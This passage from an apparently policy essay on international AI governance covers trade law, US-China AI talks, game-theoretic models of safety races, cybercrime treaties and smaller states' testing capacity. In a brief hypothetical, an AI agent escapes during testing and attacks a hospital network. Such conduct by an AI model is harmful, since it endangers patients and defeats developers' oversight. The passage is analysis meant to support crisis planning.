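Trager and colleagues argue that such trade bans can be legal. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let states restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel would ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the new organisation could supply. That last argument is of limited use for language models, because the agreement covers goods and most customers use a model as an online service.

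The greater legal risk comes from certifying states rather than developers. A careful developer in an uncertified country could not sell its model, however safe, and a WTO panel might well decide that testing the developer directly would restrict trade less. In a close precedent from the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, even if the boat that caught them had used turtle-safe nets. The WTO's appeals body ruled in 1998 that the ban was unjustifiable discrimination. It accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had agreed to recognise different programmes that worked equally well and had tried in good faith to negotiate.

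An AI alliance could learn from this by letting a developer in an uncertified state apply for its own certificate, with inspections at its own expense. That would shift some of the pressure from the state's government to the developer. The alliance should also accept foreign rules that achieve the same result in another way.

Winning the legal argument at the WTO might not settle the dispute. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. Large countries that object to a ban are more likely to retaliate with tariffs than to wait for a panel. The EU's carbon border charge carries the same risk.

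## Membership: the United States, China and the race between developers

Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, where only those two governments can inspect them. The European Union can bar an unsafe model from its market, but an alliance without the United States and China could not make a developer in California or Hangzhou test a model it only uses internally. Wilkinson and colleagues put American private investment in AI at $110 billion, expected Chinese AI investment to reach $98 billion in 2025, and write that the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. A baseline for how companies build models therefore needs at least one of the two governments, and probably both, because each worries about falling behind the other.

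### What the two governments want

The United States does not want an international regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US position hardly changed after AI agents broke into real computers in summer 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, President Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. He rejected global regulation again in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

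Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no reason to regulate AI companies by treaty because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home whenever it likes. They overlook that only an agreement could give the United States a say in how Chinese developers test their models.

When the United States organises its allies on AI, it usually focuses on supply chains. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries seeking secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing equipment. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. A nine-government accord with a similar aim followed in November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* describes it as an effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks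 from risks involving China. Neither arrangement sets a standard for testing models.

The United States objects to a global body, but China says it wants one. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and published an action plan for global governance. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards during the Washington visit. A global body would need inspections to have any force, but Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

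Chinese researchers have gone further than their government. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), co-led by a Beijing institute and a Cambridge researcher, proposed a system centred on the UN and blamed export controls for reducing the scope for cooperation. The second report from the same World Internet Conference programme, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), is much more practical. It suggests that countries begin with joint evaluations and gradually explore accepting each other's results. It also calls for specialist contact points in each country, with agreed deadlines for responding to incidents, and suggests that governments consult verification records when they buy AI systems.

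Many Western proposals contain the same ideas, which suggests that technical disagreement is not the main obstacle. But the report's political weight is uncertain. It says it represents no country's position, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax but none of the leading American developers.

### What the two sides wrote down and what they only said

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The two countries discussed AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In early September they were preparing the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety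 dialogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

After Xi's visit later that month, each government published a list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on AI, which are nearly identical. The White House said the countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

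Neither text defines what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". It also reports that the United States tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

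| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written lists, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written lists, September |
| Which incidents to report, and how quickly | Nowhere in the two lists |
| Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks in November, without details |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of the November meeting |
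| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview in November |

Bessent's version is also hard to interpret. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but comply with the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A narrower promise from November 2024 is better documented. After President Biden met Xi in Lima, the White House put in writing that both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

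### A standard that companies from both countries wrote

Chinese and American companies have worked together on at least one standard. In September 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva, published a security standard for the supply chain of large language models. Ant, Baidu and Tencent worked on it with Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Hale in *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition*. The standard covers a model's whole life cycle and aims to prevent data leaks, tampering with models and rule-breaking by suppliers. Reviewers and co-authors included Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and a regional branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

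Supply chain security was probably an easier subject to agree on, because every company loses if someone tampers with a model on its way to a customer, and none gains a lead by leaving its supply chain insecure. The standard is voluntary and does not cover dangerous abilities, so it is little evidence of whether the same companies could agree on when to hold back a model. Political conditions have also worsened. Four months after the standard was published, the US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies.

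### Why a race is harder than free-riding

A country that burns coal while others cut their emissions saves money and still benefits from their cuts. In a race between AI developers, however, one that skips its tests may take customers, and perhaps a lasting lead, from those that test. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast, on the grounds that the winner of a technology race gains a large advantage over everyone else.

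A country that cuts emissions alone wastes some money, but a developer that tests alone may lose the market, so it needs much firmer assurance that its rivals are testing too. Money also helps less, because no fund the size of the ozone fund could compensate a developer for coming second. But a delay that applies to everyone does less harm than it seems to, because developers who all wait three weeks for test results still finish in the same order.

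Nobody knows how big the prize for winning is, and no developer has kept a decisive lead for long. But as Han, Pereira and colleagues point out, developers may cut corners because they believe they are in a race, whether or not they are.

### The race as a game

Han, Pereira and colleagues model the race as a game between two developers. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1, or skips them and works faster, in this example 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. A developer that takes precautions needs 100 rounds to finish. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which the two split if they tie, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

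If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, the model gives these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer gets** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Careless developer gets** | 61 | 31 |

Two careful developers each get 51 per round, which is half the prize spread over 100 rounds (50) plus half the market (2), minus the cost of precautions (1). A careless developer with a careful rival finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round. Its market share adds 2.4, and it has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, which gives 152.4 × 0.4, or about 61. Each developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both end up with 31 instead of 51.

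The researchers then imagine 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If *s* is the speed of a careless developer compared with a careful one, two thresholds follow when the prize is large:

- Developers as a group do better with precautions if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*.
- Precautions spread without any outside pressure if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

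With *s* at 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, everyone would be better off if developers took precautions, but more and more developers skip them. Below 33 per cent, skipping precautions is the better choice in the model, based on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the careless developer. Including harm to the public would make precautions worthwhile at lower risk.

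Two common ways to encourage cooperation fail in this game. One is for players to start out cooperating and then copy each other's last move, which works in many repeated games. The other is to take away a careless developer's earnings for each round in which it is caught. Neither changes the outcome, because the prize at the end outweighs anything a player loses along the way.

A careful developer might slow a careless rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research, though this would also slow the careful developer somewhat. In the simulations, such punishment reduced carelessness between the two thresholds even when it was not very efficient. Very efficient punishment also discouraged risk-taking at low levels of risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoided that side effect, but they usually did less to promote safety.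 Han, Pereira and colleagues therefore favour penalties when the risk is known to be high and rewards when nobody can yet estimate it.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let the two developers sign an agreement first. Only a developer that has signed can be punished for carelessness. There are five strategies:

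- refuse to sign and skip the precautions
- refuse to sign but take them anyway
- sign and cheat
- sign and keep the promise
- sign, keep the promise and punish cheats

Honest signatories drop their precautions when a rival refuses to sign, so refusing gives the rival no head start. At low risk, most developers openly refuse to sign and skip precautions. In the lower part of the range between the thresholds, developers that punish cheats become the most common. At higher risk, most take precautions without signing anything.

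The effect of punishment depends partly on how much it slows the punisher. Suppose a penalty reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it slows the punisher by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat still finishes first. Some cheats survived in the simulations where punishing slowed the punisher more. An outside institution is not in the race, so it can impose the penalty without falling behind. This worked about as well as punishment by rivals, but a penalty half as large was less effective because it only slowed the cheat to the speed of an honest developer.

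An alliance should therefore choose penalties that delay an offender, such as blocking a release or cutting off its supply of chips. But the model treats all developers as identical and assumes that a rival's carelessness becomes visible one round later. With frontier models, detection is the hardest part, so the model is more useful for designing penalties than for judging whether an alliance could detect violations.

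### Start with like-minded states

A small group of states that trust each other could agree on tests quickly and share secret results. If the United States belonged, the group would include most leading developers outside China. If Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also belonged, it would control most production of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and so could impose the kind of penalty that works in the game.

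Washington already restricts chip sales to China for another purpose. Its export controls depend on the chip and the buyer's country, so a Chinese developer cannot get more chips by testing its models thoroughly. A safety alliance could use chips to change Chinese developers' behaviour only if its members were willing to sell more to those that complied, and American politicians would resist that. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

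A group without the United States would have few frontier developers to inspect, though it could offer access to a large market, especially if the EU belonged. It could write good tests and require them in its member countries, then wait for the United States or China to take an interest.

### Start with the two powers

The United States and China have authority over most of the developers in the race, and two governments can negotiate faster than twenty. If both required the same tests, neither country's companies would fall behind the other's by complying. Other states could join later, and Brookings lists that expansion among the issues the two sides need to settle.

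An incident channel is a sensible place to begin because it requires no inspections. Suppose an American company's agent escaped during a test and attacked a hospital network in Chengdu. China might think the attack was deliberate. American officials could call within the hour to explain what had happened and which internet addresses to block. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before such an emergency.

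Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The choice of negotiators is another weakness. Trade officials now coordinate the AI talks, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Their frequent meetings help, but the analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Negotiators could then exchange a safety rule for concessions on chips or soybeans, and the rule could lapse when the trade truce does.

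Neither government has accepted anything resembling a baseline standard. The United States rejects international regulation, and China is unlikely to let Americans examine its companies' model weights. Both might accept rules that each government enforces on its own developers, with joint tests of released models as a check. But each would have to take the other's word about unreleased models.

### Have a text ready for the next crisis

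Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can resolve this deadlock. In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a British research institute, they argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, and that governments should prepare for one now. They recommend drafting treaty texts in separable parts, with agreed red lines, and giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis. They also say that governments should decide in advance what would trigger emergency action, and that developers would need tested ways to shut models down.

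The Chernobyl disaster, one of the paper's examples, supports the case for drafting early. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help when an accident occurs. They moved this fast partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Similarly, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 by expanding a ten-year-old forum. The fast agreements were narrow, however. A general convention on nuclear safety took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

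Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the crisis can't be undone, as with a stolen or openly released model that helps people make weapons. A crisis also doesn't reliably produce cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and an AI disaster in which the United States and China suspected each other could end the talks altogether. The Call for Control, the US-China channel and the Paris Declaration followed within months of a milder crisis, the break-ins of summer 2026, but none created a binding duty to test a model.

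A prepared text has the best chance if it is short. It could require a government to notify the others within a day, make the developer stop the model and preserve its records, and admit a technical team from a list agreed in advance. These duties would not go out of date as quickly as a list of dangerous test scores. Governments could also rehearse the duties. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report suggests learning from multinational health exercises such as Polaris II, which the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to practise sharing information and moving staff across borders. The United States and China could take part in a similar exercise for AI without accepting a regulator or an inspector.

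## Smaller states: seats, testing capacity and the risk of rival treaties

If the United States and China agree on rules for frontier models, other governments will have to decide whether to adopt rules they did not write. They faced the same choice over cybercrime after a mostly European group of states wrote a treaty in 2001. Several large countries refused to join, and the UN later produced a second treaty that overlaps with the first.

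### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Its members had negotiated the text with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Parties must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, damaging data and committing computer fraud. They must also give their police powers to secure electronic evidence and help with each other's investigations.

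Another state that wants to join first drafts a law that meets the treaty's requirements, then writes to the Council of Europe. Reviewers examine the country's criminal law, police powers and human-rights safeguards (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). Every existing party must consent, and the Council's committee of ministers must approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority.

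A training office in Romania helps countries to get that far. When the Council of Europe invited Antigua and Barbuda to accede in September 2025, it credited earlier training and said the invitation would allow more support (*Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia have been invited to accede*, 2025). A small state can therefore get help before it takes on any obligations.

By July 2026 the convention had 82 parties. Ireland and South Africa had signed without ratifying, and another 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). All 97 have a seat on the treaty's committee, though only parties are full members. The committee assesses how parties carry out the treaty and drafts additions to it, but it cannot penalise anyone. The treaty also influences non-members, since about 85 per cent of the world's states have drawn on it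 for their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project, India has brought its law largely into line with the convention but won't join, partly because it had no part in the drafting. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo cite a similar complaint from other countries in the Global South that it is "in name and spirit a European convention". But taking part in the negotiations doesn't determine whether a country joins. South Africa took part and never ratified, citing its sovereignty, while Brazil eventually joined after years of hesitation, despite having had no seat at the negotiations.

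### A second treaty, written at the UN

Russia used this discontent. It circulated a draft UN convention in 2017, and two years later the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start negotiations, despite American and European opposition. Western governments had spent years encouraging others to join the Budapest Convention while resisting a universal treaty. After losing the vote, they had to negotiate over a project Russia had started.

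The final UN cybercrime convention was much less authoritarian than Russia's draft. On the last day of talks in August 2024, Iran forced a series of votes on removing human-rights safeguards, but only about twenty states supported removal each time. The safeguards survived because Australia, Canada, Colombia, Iceland, Mexico, the EU and others refused to weaken them further, according to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*. A commentary in Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes the wider participation as a victory for middle countries.

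The UN Cybercrime Convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 countries signed. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including Australia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it (Dutch government treaty database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

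| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members and four other states | A committee open to all UN members |
| Who can join | States that the existing parties accept after a legal review | Any UN member |
| Status | 82 parties | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications |
| Offences | Mainly crimes against or by means of computers | Eleven articles of offences, plus crimes under other UN treaties when someone commits them with a computer |
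| Evidence that parties must help to obtain | For any crime | For the listed offences and any crime punishable by at least four years in prison |

Human-rights groups object most to the last row. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Techdirt (2025), points out that many countries can punish criticism of the government, peaceful protest, same-sex relationships or investigative journalism with four or more years in prison. A government could ask another for a dissident's emails and present the request as ordinary police work. Human Rights Watch (2024) also says the treaty's safeguards are limited, often optional and in some cases unenforceable. Technology companies share many of these concerns.

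Supporters reply that a state may refuse a request that discriminates on grounds such as religion or political opinion. Unlike earlier UN crime treaties, the UN treaty also rules out any reading that would permit suppressing free expression. The Budapest Convention's evidence rules are just as broad, so breadth alone can't make the UN treaty more dangerous. The bigger difference is that the Budapest parties examine most newcomers' laws before admitting them, and the UN treaty has no such test. Under the UN treaty, a dissident's protection depends mainly on whether the government that receives the request is willing to refuse it.

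The UN treaty could also become broader. Its members agreed to consider a protocol on additional crimes, and a UN meeting will discuss this in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. Russia's proposals include extremism, "offenses involving historical content" and a clause covering other harmful acts committed through computers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence. Governments have not agreed on how far civil society groups may take part in the treaty's meetings.

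The UN and Budapest cybercrime conventions can at least coexist. According to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, 32 of the countries that signed the UN convention in Hanoi were already parties to the Budapest Convention, and the UN text borrows from the earlier one. Rival AI alliances would be harder to reconcile if each issued its own safety certificates, because a developer could choose the alliance with the easier tests.

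The Council of Europe has repeated part of the Budapest pattern with AI. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). China is now inviting many of the countries that had no seat in the negotiations to join its own AI organisation.

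An alliance that wants to avoid a rival treaty should invite these countries while it can still change the text of its own. It would also need an admission test, because some of what members share, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, would help a hostile government. The alliance could combine the Budapest and UN approaches by letting any state join, vote on the rules and receive ordinary test results, but showing the dangerous details only to states that pass a security review.

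### Who writes the science

States can also gain influence by helping to decide what counts as established fact. Governments do this unusually directly through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research. Scientists write a long report from published studies and draft a summary for policymakers, which delegates from 195 governments then approve line by line. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), this process makes governments more likely to use the findings, but an assessment usually takes five to seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts to reach a compromise.

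A formal vote does not give every country equal influence. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 experts from 90 countries, and 44 per cent came from developing countries or former communist economies, which have more than four-fifths of the world's people. The share rose to 51 per cent for the seventh assessment. Small delegations also struggle with the approval sessions. The March 2023 session ran two days late, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before it ended. An alliance that gives small states a vote should therefore pay for the staff they need to use it.

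AI has no equivalent of the IPCC, but three newer processes divide up similar work:

| | Who takes part | Who settles the text | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | The chair, Yoshua Bengio | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | The experts | Work in 2026 that included a warning about loss of control |
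| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | The co-chairs summarise the discussion | Meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |

None of the three can set a rule, inspect a developer or penalise anyone.

Britain commissioned the AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Pouget and colleagues note that most of the countries involved were rich, and that Britain alone set the procedures. The report covered only the risks of advanced AI, although many governments care at least as much about its benefits. In a published dissent, Ireland's representative called the report's tone "excessively negative". The narrow scope and the chair's control probably explain how the writers finished an interim report in about six months.

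The UN panel has a broader base. No more than two of its 40 members may have the same nationality, so the United States and China cannot dominate it. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended that the UN involve governments closely in a slower, wider report like the IPCC's, while independent scientists elsewhere wrote an annual report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on risks without gaining governments' support. The UN nevertheless created an independent panel and put governments in a separate dialogue. This lets the panel respond to events within months, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never approved the report. The faster design still seems better for a safety alliance, because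 an IPCC-style assessment of frontier models would be years out of date when it appeared.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into their rules

Many states without a frontier developer are writing AI rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 19 countries and the EU, which they call "AI middle-powers", meaning places that host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets, regional standing or regulations. The sample ranges from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, so it includes several countries with far more influence than the smaller states discussed here.

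Five researchers searched laws, regulators' guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and asked outside experts to check the results. They looked for four kinds of provision: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. The final set contained 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions.

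Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 85 of the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April and had nothing that met the criteria.

The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing, 90 allow self-assessment and only six are binding. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its findings list South Korea as a second case. Eleven jurisdictions have a safety institute or similar body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

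Incident reporting is weaker still. Half the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and 19 of the 27 existing provisions specify no consequence for failing to report. Within the sample, only EU law requires a model's provider to report a serious incident. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, which uses a different method and a different set of 24 countries, found a similar weakness, with fewer than 30 per cent having reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

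Even the strictest rules set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's. An alliance could fix this fairly easily by agreeing on one number. It would have more trouble aligning the fifteen jurisdictions that define what they regulate only in words, often by the kind of content a model produces.

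The mapping leaves out military and national security rules, and it covers what documents require rather than what people do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's rules may have more effect than their legal status suggests. The four categories draw on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

Some scholars think these countries should not try to regulate frontier developers. Anton Leicht argues that such efforts are politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already do this through procurement rules, bank supervision and online safety law. That is a sensible use of limited power, but it leaves testing the models themselves to others.

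### What smaller states can offer and what they need

A government with a small market has little leverage on its own. Small states would have to share one rule before a developer found it worth complying, like the two groups of countries in the earlier market-access example.

Smaller states can also gain leverage by offering energy and sites for data centres. Kenya generates most of its electricity from renewable sources, including geothermal steam, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre there. A host government can make inspections a condition of a building permit. But a company that hasn't started building can go to a neighbouring country with fewer conditions, so governments in a region would do better to agree on their conditions first.

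Minerals are less useful for this purpose. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and raised prices by restricting exports in 2025. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo over AI safety would hurt carmakers much more than AI developers.

Votes matter most at the UN, where African states hold 54 of the 193 in the General Assembly. The resolution that started the cybercrime negotiations passed by a margin of 19, so a group of 54 can decide whether negotiations on a second AI treaty begin. The founders of any alliance therefore have a reason to offer African governments something early.

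Smaller states' needs depend on what they already have. Singapore has skilled evaluators and has led several of the safety institutes' joint tests. It also publishes testing tools, including AI Verify, which lists specific attacks to try on a model. Schwab and colleagues found that none of this testing guidance is binding. Singapore mostly needs access to unreleased models, and it could train evaluators from other countries in return.

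Kenya belongs to the institutes' network and signed September's Call for Control. It has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a bill before parliament would place duties on model providers, have a regulator accredit AI auditors and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. If the bill passes, Kenya will need money and trained staff to enforce it. It will also need tests in its own languages, because English results alone would not have revealed the weak Kiswahili safeguards that the network's multilingual exercise found.

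Sierra Leone is the only African government listed as a signatory to the Paris Declaration. It joined the Budapest Convention in April 2024, according to the Council of Europe (2026), so it has experience adopting rules that others wrote. It has fewer than ten million people, so a full laboratory for frontier models would be a poor use of its budget. It would gain more from timely warnings, test results that officials can understand, and a few specialists who can check how a model behaves in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language.

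Sharing the work would make testing affordable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough test costs $2 million and an alliance wants to test 20 models a year. One country would pay $40 million to do this alone, but twenty countries could pay $2 million each. If a local-language test costs another $100,000 per model, a country could spend $500,000 to test the five models its people use most. The whole programme would cost less than a third of what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund gives out in an average year, and members could divide the bill according to national income so that Sierra Leone paid very little.

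### Build a model together or share the testing?

Smaller states also risk losing access to the best models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 1 July, after the stated reason proved exaggerated.

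In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue from this episode that a country like Sweden must either depend on foreign models that another government may switch off, or use less AI and fall behind. They propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, for example, while others supplied chips or specialised data. Members would be sure of access to the models and could decide how to train them and how fast to proceed.

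Until recently this would have required one enormous data centre. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap until at least 2030. Kaplan reports that better algorithms now account for most progress, which makes the gap look less decisive. But leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, so the partnership would have to discover its own.

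Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first. It would add another developer to the race, with the same conflict of interest as the joint project in Belfield's plan. After spending billions to catch up, the partnership might find it hard to delay a release because of a worrying test result.

Governments have so far done little more than express interest. In the February 2026 *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, the two governments agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a "foundational design principle". The statement includes no budget or timetable. Even if the project goes ahead, Kenya and Sierra Leone would probably be customers rather than builders, and would depend on a different group of foreign governments.

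At the other extreme, a state can accept other countries' tests. As in the Common Criteria arrangement, this costs little but leaves the state dependent on the testers' choices and exposed to their mistakes. The state may not be able to rely on EU rules either. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether those rules will change the models that companies sell everywhere, or only the paperwork they give European customers.

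A joint testing centre is a better first step for most smaller states. It would cost far less than a frontier model, and members could test the languages and risks that matter to them. It could start with open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw once evaluators have downloaded them. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, but market-access rules also control them least. For closed models, members could make access for the centre's evaluators a condition of public contracts. They could write the contracts so that an order like the one in June would suspend the developer's sales as well as the tests. If the bridge powers later build their own model, they should give the centre the same access and let it publish its findings.
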